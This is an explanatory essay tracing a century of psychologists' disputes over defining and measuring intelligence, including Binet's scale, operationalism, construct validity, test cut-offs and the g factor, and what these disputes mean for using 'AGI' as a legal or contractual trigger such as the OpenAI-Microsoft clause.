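# What psychology's disputes over defining intelligence imply for "AGI" as a legal or contractual trigger

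## What does a legal trigger need from a definition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers and companies use the term to describe a goal, and lawyers and legislators have also made it a trigger, which is a condition in a contract, charter or law that changes someone's rights or duties when it is met. The best-known example is the agreement under which Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows that clause from 2019 to its apparent end in April 2026.

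Billions of dollars depended on the term "AGI", but AI experts do not agree on what would satisfy it. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about what intelligence is, yet in that time they have built tests that predict how people do at school and at work. A contract needs more from a definition, because it has to yield a yes or a no on a particular day, for parties who may want opposite answers.

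### The 1921 and 1986 symposia

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked fourteen prominent American psychologists what they took intelligence to be, how group tests could best measure it, and what research should come next. It published the replies under the title *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Edward Thorndike of Columbia University's Teachers College defined intellect as the power to give good responses, judged by truth or fact. Lewis Terman of Stanford defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, S. S. Colvin of Brown University as the capacity to learn, and Rudolf Pintner of Ohio State as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations. L. L. Thurstone of the Carnegie Institute of Technology defined it as the capacity to check an instinctive reaction before it has fully formed and to rework it by imagining what else one might do.

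These answers disagree about what counts as intelligent. Colvin counted an animal that learns only by trial and error as intelligent, and considered this a merit of his definition. Terman's definition excludes the animal, and Thurstone's seems to as well, since the animal imagines nothing beforehand. Observing the animal further would not settle the disagreement, because the psychologists agree about what it does.

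Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who pioneered the statistical study of mental tests, read the symposium with exasperation. "Chaos itself can go no farther!" he wrote in 1927, and from then on he either avoided the word "intelligence" or put it in quotation marks. Arthur Jensen retells the episode in *The g Factor* (1998) and sides with Spearman.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with a new group of experts (25 according to Jensen, 24 according to the reference publisher EBSCO). They compared the two sets of answers and concluded that "substantial disagreement on a single definition still abounds", but they found that the emphasis had shifted from testing and schooling to information processing. Jensen thought the situation was nearly as chaotic as in 1921 and proposed that psychologists drop the word "intelligence", as chemists had dropped "phlogiston".

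Jensen built his work on the g factor, a statistical summary of what different mental tests have in common, and believed that it made the word "intelligence" unnecessary. Others found more agreement in the same material. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, reported that learning and adaptation to the environment were prominent in both symposia, and that the main novelty of 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. Sternberg and Karami (2021), in *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*, went further and called adaptation a point of good agreement about what intelligence is for. Sternberg has a stake here too, since adaptation is central to his own theory. But the registered report *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* offers outside support for some convergence. It reports that one definition has had widespread,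 though not unanimous, support among experts since the mid-1990s. That definition describes a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn from experience, and 52 experts signed the statement that contains it.

Both readings can be right. Experts can agree that intelligence serves adaptation, much as doctors agree that health is the good functioning of the body. But that definition of health gives a doctor almost no help in deciding whether a particular pilot is fit to fly.

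Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter compiled the largest collection of definitions of intelligence: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they argue that the usual pessimism about defining intelligence is overdone, because many of the entries express the same idea in different words. They combined the recurring features (an agent acting in an environment, success at some goal, adaptability to other goals and environments) into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This is a good summary and covers machines as easily as people, but it does not specify how wide the range must be or how much success is enough.

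### From "intelligence" to "AGI"

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. It caught on in the 2000s among researchers who wanted to distinguish machines with broad abilities from programs built for a single task. Peter Voss, in an entry in Legg and Hutter's collection, already used the term and its abbreviation, and required such a system to be able to learn anything and to improve its own cognitive ability.

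OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which Willison quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition refers to paid work instead of learning. It is in one respect more concrete than anything the psychologists offered in 1921, since statisticians can count wages and output. But "most", "humans" and "outperform" are all ambiguous. Suppose that an AI system outperforms people at 60 of the 100 kinds of task for which employers pay, and that those 60 account for 40 per cent of all wages. The system then does "most" of the work if we count tasks, but not if we count wages. "Humans" might mean average workers or the best in each trade, and "outperform" might refer to quality, speed or cost. What counts as "most" may also change as the technology improves, because a task's share of economic value may shrink once machines do it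 for almost nothing.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested this kind of ambiguity on the sample claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He grouped published definitions into families by what each counts as an achievement, then checked which ones the claim met. It met definitions based on task performance, but not those based on a psychological profile of abilities, efficiency in learning new skills, or a ladder of capability levels. He could not decide whether it met the economic definitions, which include OpenAI's, without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not hold for the systems of late 2026. The disagreement among the families is more likely to last, since they measure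 different things.

### What people use definitions for

Some of the confusion comes from expecting one definition to serve several purposes. A definition can explain a concept, guide measurement by specifying what a tester should observe and count, or settle a dispute by giving both sides a result that binds them.

Thurstone's 1921 contribution shows how much the first two of these differ. After several pages on instinct and inhibition, Thurstone set his definition aside and turned to testing. For administrative purposes, a school or an employer needed only a test that predicted success at a specified task, and such a test would probably work better if it also picked up persistence and other traits that are not intelligence. Measuring intelligence itself was much harder, he wrote, and he was not sure anyone had ever done it.

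A legal trigger also needs a definition that can settle disputes. Jensen described formal definitions as neutral conventions that scientists adopt "in order to get on with their job", and thought it senseless to quarrel over them. That is reasonable among scientists, because a researcher who dislikes a convention can use another and report the result, but a company that loses a licence under a convention has good reason to dispute it.

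### Five requirements

Consider a contract that works. A farmer buys a policy that pays out if a named weather station records less than 100 millimetres of rain between 1 June and 31 August. The policy contains no definition of drought, and it does not need one. It has these five things instead:

- a stated condition (rainfall at that station, between those dates);
- evidence that arrives in time (the reading is ready in September, when the farmer needs the money);
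- a cut-off (100 millimetres);
- someone who decides (the weather service that runs the station);
- resistance to manipulation by the parties (neither the farmer nor the insurer can get at the gauge).

The policy's drawback is that rain can fall on the station and miss the farm, leaving the farmer with a drought and no payment. The rain gauge is a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for what the farmer cares about, and its reading may not match conditions on the farm.

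OpenAI's 2018 wording does badly by comparison. Its condition is ambiguous. Nobody regularly compiles evidence on how AI systems compare with people across the whole economy, and such a study might take longer than the parties could wait. "Most" looks like a cut-off but has no unit. The wording names no one to decide whether the condition has been met. A company that builds the systems also has considerable influence over the evidence, since it chooses what to train, what to test and when to publish. None of this is a fault in a mission statement, which is what OpenAI was writing, but it becomes one when rights depend on the wording.

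A legal trigger does not have to fix its test in advance. Lawyers distinguish between a rule, which does so, as a speed limit does, and a standard, which leaves judgement for later, as "reasonable speed" does. Judges routinely apply standards such as "reasonable care". A vague condition can therefore work if the parties have named a decider they both trust and provided evidence to assess. The vaguer the condition, the more the outcome depends on who decides. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone assessing a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. When a criterion's author profits from a particular verdict, he argues, the criterion is less fit to serve as a public standard, though that does not make it false.

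### Reading a test score

When the evidence for a trigger is a score, the cut-off is only as good as that score. Psychologists have developed a vocabulary for this, and an example with four people is enough to explain most of it.

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan score 13, 19, 21 and 27 on a test. The mean is 20, and the scores are 7, 1, 1 and 7 points away from it. The squares of those distances are 49, 1, 1 and 49, and their average, 25, is the variance. The square root of the variance, 5, is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean.

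The IQ scale rescales such scores so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Dan is 7 points above the mean, or 1.4 standard deviations, so his IQ on this test is 100 + 1.4 × 15 = 121. Ann's is 79. Real test-makers use a large sample of people of the same age instead of four friends. When scores follow a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 44 falls below 70. An IQ is therefore a position relative to other people, not an amount of anything, so an IQ of 120 is not twice an IQ of 60 in the way that 120 kilograms is twice 60 kilograms. Thurstone proposed a scale of this general kind in 1921, when testers still expressed a child's score as a mental age.

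Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 1 (they rise and fall in perfect step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls). If the four take a second test and score the same as before, the correlation is 1. If Cara and Dan instead trade scores, so that Cara gets 27 and Dan 21, it drops to 0.64.

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated, and testers often express reliability as the correlation between two rounds of the same test. Boring (1923), in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, observed that an adult's score on a given test does not change greatly over time. Jensen puts the reliability of typical IQ tests at 0.90 to 0.95, higher than that of the heights and weights recorded in a doctor's office. The remaining 5 to 10 per cent of the variance in scores comes from error. The standard error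 of measurement is the typical distance between an observed score and the score that error-free testing would give. It equals the standard deviation times the square root of the error's share of the variance, which for an IQ test is about 3.4 points at a reliability of 0.95 and 4.7 points at 0.90. If someone's rights depended on a line at 70, an observed score of 72 would leave real doubt about which side of the line they belonged on.

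Validity is how well a measure captures the property it is meant to capture, or supports the use someone makes of it. Measuring a child's head with a tape measure gives nearly the same figure every time but doesn't show whether the child can read. Validity also varies with the use. Thorndike expected a twelve-year-old's test score to predict later "book-learning" rather accurately, the handling of machines, crops and merchandise less accurately, and the understanding of other people perhaps less accurately still.

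Thurstone warned testers not to assume that a new test predicts success in a job just because it correlates well with another test that does. Testers of the day were making this assumption with the Army Alpha, the written test that the United States Army gave to recruits in the First World War. Even if the Army Alpha has a correlation of 0.7 with both the new test and success in the job, the correlation between the new test and success in the job can be zero, because the part of the Army Alpha that overlaps with the new test may not be the part that matters for the work. Thurstone thought the only safe option was to check the new test against the job directly.

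## How did psychologists measure intelligence without agreeing on what it is?

### Binet's sorting problem

The first workable intelligence test was made to solve an administrative problem. The Paris schools were setting up special classes for children with intellectual disabilities, and somebody had to decide which children belonged in them. Doctors already diagnosed these disabilities, but according to Akbay in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, their terms meant different things in different countries and even to different doctors. The psychologist Alfred Binet joined the committee working on the problem and, with Théodore Simon, produced a scale in 1905.

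Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, asked examiners to establish only a child's present intellectual level, not its cause or whether it would improve. The scale consisted of thirty short tests of increasing difficulty, and an examination took at most twenty minutes. In the first test, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In later tests, the child had to put five identical-looking boxes in order of weight, or work out what time a clock would show if its hands changed places. In the last, the child had to explain the difference between esteem and affection.

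Binet described the intelligence scale he developed with Simon as "not a theoretical work", and he mocked psychologists who devised tests from theory alone. He and Simon tried out many tests at the Salpêtrière hospital and in primary schools, and kept the ones that proved useful. They checked the tests mainly against children's ages and teachers' opinions. If 20% of six-year-olds, 55% of eight-year-olds and 85% of ten-year-olds pass an item, it helps to place a child on a scale of development, but an item that half the children pass at every age doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl later pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that people first valued the scale because its results tended to match teachers' judgements. If the results hadn't matched, testers would have discarded the scale, as they had already discarded reaction-time tests.

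Binet thought the core of intelligence was judgement, or good sense, and he designed many of the tests to tempt children who lacked it into absurd answers. Minton (1998), in *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals"*, attributes to Francis Galton an earlier theory that tied intelligence to the sharpness of the senses. Binet rejected that theory, noting that Helen Keller was blind and deaf and very intelligent. But he did not base the scale entirely on his own theory either. Nobody can test the judgement of a child under two, so for the youngest children he accepted signs of coordination, attention and memory instead.

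Binet expected families to try to influence the result of an examination. Parents who wanted to keep a child in the ordinary school would insist that the child understood everything, while those who wanted free board and lodging in an institution might even teach the child to feign disability. He therefore wanted examiners to rely mainly on what the child did in front of them and to treat the parents' account as secondary. This made manipulation harder, though a well-coached child could still fail on purpose.

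Binet also denied that the scale measured intelligence as a ruler measures length. It put children in order, which was all a school needed for filling a special class, and he held that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined part of this passage in his copy and wrote "meaning?". Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, treats this note as the moment when American testing lost sight of the distinction between ordering and measuring.

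### Boring's definition

By the early 1920s the army's wartime tests had made intelligence testing a public controversy in the United States. Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in the *New Republic*, warning in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that people easily take a test for something "like a foot rule or a pair of scales" because its results are numbers. The following year the magazine published *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* by the psychologist Edwin Boring, who noted that he had written it before Lippmann's latest series appeared. The article contains Boring's best-known sentence: "Intelligence is what the tests test."

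Boring defended this definition as "the only point of departure for a rigorous discussion of the tests", to hold until research justified something broader, though out of context it reads as a refusal to answer the question. He called it narrow and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, since "intelligence" already meant much more in ordinary speech. The research he had in mind would give people an intelligence test, measure some other ability, and calculate the correlation between the two. Boring took a correlation of 0.6 to mean that the other ability was about 60 per cent intelligence. Psychologists now square the correlation to find the shared variance, which gives 36 per cent, but his research plan does not depend on which figure is used.

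Boring's article also shows how an everyday name for a technical quantity can mislead people. Army psychologists had found that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. This alarmed the public because the word "mental" led people to read a test result as a description of the whole mind. Boring explained that scores on these tests stop rising at about that age, much as height stops increasing at about twenty, while skill and knowledge go on accumulating. Even some competent army surgeons had scored low. A definition like Boring's is harmless among people who keep it in mind, but newspaper readers had no reason to do so.

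### Operationalism

A philosophy to support such definitions came from physics four years later. Percy Bridgman of Harvard had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge failed at those pressures. He had to build new ones and ask what "pressure" meant where no gauge had ever worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, traces his ideas to this problem and to Einstein's theory of relativity. Physicists before Einstein had talked about two distant events happening at the same moment without specifying how anyone would check. Bridgman thought relativity would not have shocked physicists if they had been more careful about procedures.

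Bridgman's remedy, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), was to tie each concept to a procedure: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations." On this view, length is what we get by laying a metre stick along an object. Astronomers find the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light, so strictly speaking they are measuring something else.

S. S. Stevens, a student of Boring's, became the most aggressive promoter of operationism in psychology. The doctrine appealed to behaviourists, who wanted to replace reports of private experience with public observation. Edward Tolman, for instance, defined hunger in his rats as the time since they were last fed. An operational definition identifies a concept with the procedure used to measure it, as does a contract that equates AGI with a sum of profit.

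Taken strictly, the doctrine makes every measurement procedure define its own concept. Bridgman accepted this, and he allowed physicists to use one name for two concepts only where the results agreed within experimental error. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with an unmanageable number of concepts of length and temperature and no general laws connecting them. Each new edition of an intelligence test would likewise define a new concept of intelligence. If a contract tied a payment to one edition and the publisher withdrew it, the parties would have no principled way to choose a replacement.

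A strict operational definition also makes it impossible for a test to be invalid, because intelligence is whatever that test measures. Suppose the publisher misprints the answer key, so that half the correct answers count as wrong. We would like to say that the test now measures intelligence badly, but a strict operationalist can say only that it measures something different.

Bridgman himself retreated from equating meanings with operations, conceding in 1938 that this was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He had already written privately of Stevens, "I have rather washed my hands of him." At a symposium in 1953 he complained that he had created "a Frankenstein, which has certainly got away from me", and said he had never meant to found a doctrine.

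A milder version survived in the laboratory, where psychologists use operational definitions as provisional tools. For example, the philosopher Uljana Feest told Sutton (2025), in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, that researchers first identified implicit memory as the kind of memory that priming tests reveal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feest holds that scientists use such definitions to specify "partially and temporarily" what will count as evidence of the thing they are studying. That is close to what Boring proposed in 1923.

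### How thermometers improved

Thermometry is the usual example of a measure that improved before anyone could define what it measured. Early makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on a glass tube and divided the space between them into equal degrees. Thermometers filled with different liquids therefore matched at 0 and 100, where they had been calibrated, but gave different readings at other temperatures. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, reports that when a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

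A strict operationalist would say that these are three concepts of temperature. Anyone who believes there is one temperature must say that at least two of the instruments are wrong, but it is hard to find out which. Mercury is a good choice if it expands evenly as the temperature rises, but checking that seems to require a thermometer we already trust.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood met a worse version of the problem in the eighteenth century. His kilns were hot enough to boil the mercury in a thermometer and melt its glass. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and made a temperature scale by assuming the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. The scale began at red heat, above the range of any mercury thermometer, so it didn't overlap with existing scales. When people demanded ordinary degrees, Wedgwood converted his readings to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which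 he could measure across parts of both ranges. The conversion gave 21,877 degrees for one of his furnaces.

The chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe Wedgwood's figures. On Wedgwood's scale, silver melted at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Daniell knew that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, as chemists had learned when their silver crucibles melted, and the extra fuel and draught needed to melt it could not account for so large a gap. He had no better definition of temperature, but practical knowledge of fires, fuel and melting metals was enough to show that the instrument was wrong. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast describes as beginning from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

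### Construct validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl applied the same idea to mental tests. In the early 1950s they served on an American Psychological Association committee that had to specify what evidence a publisher should gather before releasing a test. Some cases were easy because, as Thurstone had noted in 1921, an employer choosing workers needs only a test that predicts their work. But a psychologist who claims that a test measures anxiety or intelligence cannot check it against the property itself, because anxiety and intelligence are constructs, which people infer from observations and never see directly. The committee named this problem construct validity.

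Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations with observable things and with other constructs. They illustrated the method with an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an examination. If the test is meant only to predict sweating, that correlation is enough to describe how well it does so. But if its author claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead. If the critic is right, scores should correlate with career aims. If the author is right, they should not, but they should correlate with how tense students seem to people who know them. In the example, the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and hardly at all with career aims, so the anxiety interpretation looks better.

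Failed predictions can change either the test or the theory. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychologist who includes vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, line-judging and reaction time in an intelligence test. Scores on the first three correlate with each other but the other two do not, so the psychologist drops those two and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. But scores on a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the examiner explains entirely in mime, also correlate with the verbal scores, so the psychologist has to give up the verbal theory.

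People can come to trust a test more than the standard they first judged it by. They first checked thermometers against their sense of touch, yet nobody now rejects a thermometer because the room feels warmer than it reads. Teachers' judgments were an early check on Binet's scale. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists looked for something other than low intelligence that was holding the child back, rather than concluding that the test had failed. Cronbach and Meehl called this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way".

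Akbay disputes that last part. The thermometer's users gained a theory of heat that explained why the instrument worked and when it would fail. According to Akbay, intelligence testers built tests to agree with teachers and with older tests, defined intelligence by the results, and then took the correlations among tests as proof that they had been right. He calls this "degenerate bootstrapping". He grants that the leading tests have grown more reliable and less biased, but says their content has changed little in a century. The charge is strongest where the evidence is agreement with teachers or with other tests, because people built the tests to produce that agreement. It would be much weaker wherever scores predicted something that nobody had used to build the tests.

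Even if Akbay is wrong, construct validity suits researchers better than it suits parties to a dispute. Cronbach and Meehl wanted psychologists to state how far a test reflects a construct, and thought it a mistake to just say that a test "is valid". When two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct. The method also requires people to share roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

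### Existence and quantity

Some psychologists think that a network of correlations is the wrong kind of evidence. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler account, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise and fall. Children's shoe sizes correlate with vocabulary, age and school grade, so they fit fairly well into a network, but they are not a valid measure of vocabulary because learning words does not make feet grow. The paper concludes that researchers should study how an attribute produces answers to test questions, instead of collecting correlations between the attribute and others.

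This restores the possibility of error that strict operationalism removed, but intelligence tests may struggle to meet the standard, since psychologists disagree about whether IQ scores reflect any single attribute. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), a comment by Borsboom and two colleagues, considers what follows if they don't. An IQ is then an index, like the Dow Jones average of share prices, which summarises its components but doesn't cause anything. There is no true set of components, so people should choose them for practical reasons such as predictive power. Even the number of books a person owns could be included if that made the index more useful. On that reading, Boring's definition was right and no longer has to be provisional. Parties to a contract can agree on an index without believing in any underlying attribute, but the choice of components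 then becomes a matter for negotiation.

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that psychologists assumed that abilities are quantities and never seriously tested the assumption. Length is a quantity, so a metre added to ten metres is the same amount as a metre added to a hundred. Nobody has shown that the difference between IQs of 100 and 105 is the same amount of anything as the difference between 140 and 145. An attribute can have an order without being a quantity. Michell gives the example of prisons, which may be more or less secure even though each step up in security may consist of something different in kind (say, a wall at one step and better guards at the next). He thinks Binet was making this distinction when he remarked that his scale ranked children and did not measure them.

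Michell blames Stevens for hiding the problem. In 1946 Stevens defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", which makes any consistent scoring system a measurement. He had a motive, since a British scientific committee had recently criticised his loudness scale for assuming that sensations are quantities. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh have replied that some modern models do test the assumption that ability is a quantity. These models predict the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and the item's difficulty, and psychologists check the predictions against data. Michell is unpersuaded, because test-makers discard the items that fit badly, and almost any model will fit if they discard enough of them.

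If Michell is right, nobody can say that a pupil's intelligence grew faster this year than last. A cut-off can still be used, because it only requires putting people in order. But if two tests order people slightly differently, someone near the cut-off may fall above it on one test and below it on the other.

### Two good tests and one cut-off

Like Thurstone, Cronbach and Meehl were wary of treating evidence for an old test as evidence for a new one. They allowed it only when the two tests correlate so highly that almost nothing reliable in either is independent of the other. This strictness matters when a cut-off is applied, because even highly correlated tests can place different people above it.

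If a programme requires a score of at least 130 on the IQ scale, two standard deviations above the mean, only about 43 per cent of the people who pass one test would pass another that correlates with it at 0.8. In a population of 100,000, about 2,275 people would pass each test and about 980 would pass both. These figures assume that the pairs of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve.

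The reason is that most people who pass do so narrowly. Someone who scores exactly 130 on the first test is two standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.8, that person's expected score on the second test is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 124. Individual scores vary around 124 with a standard deviation of 9 points (15 × √(1 − 0.8²)), so the chance of reaching 130 again is about one in four. Someone who scored 145 the first time has a chance of about three in four, but such people are rare.

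If the programme had set its cut-off at the mean instead, about 80 per cent of those who passed one test would have passed the other. The tests are no worse at the higher cut-off. They still agree on more than 97 per cent of the population, because nearly everyone fails both, but 57 per cent of the people who pass one test fail the other. Someone defending the tests could truthfully cite the first of these figures, and a rejected applicant the second.

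The problem remains even with a single test. At a reliability of 0.95, the top of the range Jensen gave for IQ tests, about 30 per cent of people who score 130 or above would score below 130 on a retake. A rule that requires only "an IQ of 130 on a recognised test" therefore lets whoever chooses the test and the number of attempts decide many borderline cases.

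## What is the g factor, and why is it still disputed?

The choice of test would matter much less if all good intelligence tests measured the same thing. In 1904, a year before Binet and Simon published their scale, Charles Spearman concluded that such tests largely do. Psychologists still use methods derived from the statistical technique he invented, but they disagree about what he found with it.

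### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared how children did at school with how well they could tell apart musical tones, shades and weights. He tested 24 children at a village school, and three people also ranked them for cleverness or common sense. All nine correlations between the rankings and the sensory tests were positive, and they averaged 0.38. At a preparatory school, boys who did well in classics tended to do well in French (a correlation of 0.83), mathematics (0.70) and music (0.63). The lowest correlation there, 0.40, was between music and telling tones apart, so musical talent was more closely related to mathematics and French than to an ear for pitch.

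Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Later researchers have found it repeatedly, and nobody in the dispute doubts it. Kovacs and Conway (2019) add that the correlations are stronger among people with below-average scores than among those with high scores.

Spearman's explanation was that all these activities depend to different degrees on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He declined at the time to say what the function was, but later called it g and suggested that it might be a kind of mental energy. The phrase "or group of Functions" is compatible with much of what his opponents came to believe.

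Some of his conclusions went well beyond his data. When he corrected the village school's correlation of 0.38 for measurement error, three calculations gave 1.01, 1.04 and 0.96, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Because these averaged almost exactly 1, he concluded that whatever the sensory tests had in common was identical to whatever the intelligence rankings had in common, but 24 children are far too few to establish a perfect relationship.

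### Factor analysis with four tests

Factor analysis is a way of finding a small number of unseen variables that could account for a table of correlations. Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Number series | Block puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Block puzzles | | | 0.30 |

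A one-factor analysis assumes that each person has some level of g, and that each test score combines g with a remainder specific to that test, such as a special skill or luck on the day. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If the remainders are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for block puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory reproduce the whole table, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and so on.

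Analysts can't observe the loadings directly, so they calculate them from the correlations between tests. To find vocabulary's loading, the analyst multiplies its correlations with number series and block puzzles, then divides by the correlation between those two tests: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The loadings of the other two tests cancel out, so 0.64 is the square of vocabulary's loading, and the loading is 0.8.

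A test's squared loading is the share of its variance that g accounts for. For the four tests, the shares are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, which average 0.435. So g accounts for 43.5 per cent of the variance in the four tests, and the other 56.5 per cent is specific to individual tests.

The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. If one factor is enough to explain their correlations, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give the same product for each split. Here the products are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, which all equal 0.168. If fast writing also raised scores on both vocabulary and number series, their correlation might rise from 0.56 to 0.70. The first product would then be 0.21, and a single factor would no longer fit. Spearman's figures for classics, French, English and mathematics give products of 0.53, 0.52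 and 0.47, which are close but not equal.

When a single factor fits the scores, one underlying variable could have produced them, but so could something else.

### Thomson's dice

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) produced the same kind of table with dice. He invented ten "tests" and made each score the total of certain dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five, so there was no general factor. Two tests correlated because they shared dice. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with 5 in common, which gives a correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the results met Spearman's criterion for a general factor.

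Spearman replied that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson's later versions left them to chance, and the result is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a mind has 10,000 small, independent processes, so how well one works doesn't predict how well the others do. Each test uses a random share of them, and the score is the sum of how well those processes work. In this example, vocabulary uses a share of 0.64 (6,400 processes), number series 0.49, block puzzles 0.36 and digit memory 0.25.

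Of the 6,400 processes that vocabulary uses, we expect number series to use 49 per cent, or 3,136. As with the dice, the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the two totals: 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. In general, if two tests use shares p₁ and p₂, they correlate at √(p₁ × p₂). The two models give the same figure for every pair:

| Pair of tests | One general factor | Processes shared | Overlapping processes |
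|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and series | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3,136 | 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and blocks | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 2,304 | 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and digits | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 1,600 | 1,600 / 4,000 = 0.40 |
| Series and blocks | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1,764 | 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 |
| Series and digits | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 1,225 | 1,225 / 3,500 = 0.35 |
| Blocks and digits | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 900 | 900 / 3,000 = 0.30 |

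This mind has no general ability that it uses in every task, but a factor analyst would still find a g that accounts for 43.5 per cent of the variance.

Thomson's model does, however, contain something that behaves like g. If we add up how well all 10,000 processes work in each person, the total correlates with the four tests at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, exactly their loadings on Spearman's factor. Partly for this reason, Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman. He regards each process as a small piece of general ability because it may help with any test, and he thinks Thomson merely replaced one g with many small ones. He also objects to Thomson's claim that chance alone produces the pattern, because the share of processes each test uses is a fixed property of the test and plays the same role as a squared loading.

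Tredoux is right about the arithmetic, but a total is not a single cause. Two people can reach the same total with different sets of strong processes, and a biologist looking for one thing they had in common would not find it. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary similarly argue in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different accounts of how the brain works. Thomson warned in 1916 against concluding that general ability was a fiction, since he had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not settle whether it existed.

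### The case for a single cause

If the correlations cannot settle the dispute, other evidence might. Arthur Jensen, the most prominent later defender of g, called it "a source of variance in performance", meaning that people score differently partly because they differ in g. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) describes three objections that he and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's theory. First, the theory suggests that a test with a high loading on g must use much of the mind, yet some very narrow tests have high loadings. Second, searching a display for an item and searching one's memory for it seem unrelated, but scores on the two correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related but correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability,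 whereas damage to widely shared processes should impair many.

The third objection applies to both sides, since a very specific loss is no easier to explain if every ability depends on one thing. The first two are stronger. Scores on vocabulary tests and abstract pattern puzzles both correlate strongly with g, although people solve one by remembering words and the other by reasoning about shapes. Spearman took this as a sign that the content of a test hardly matters.

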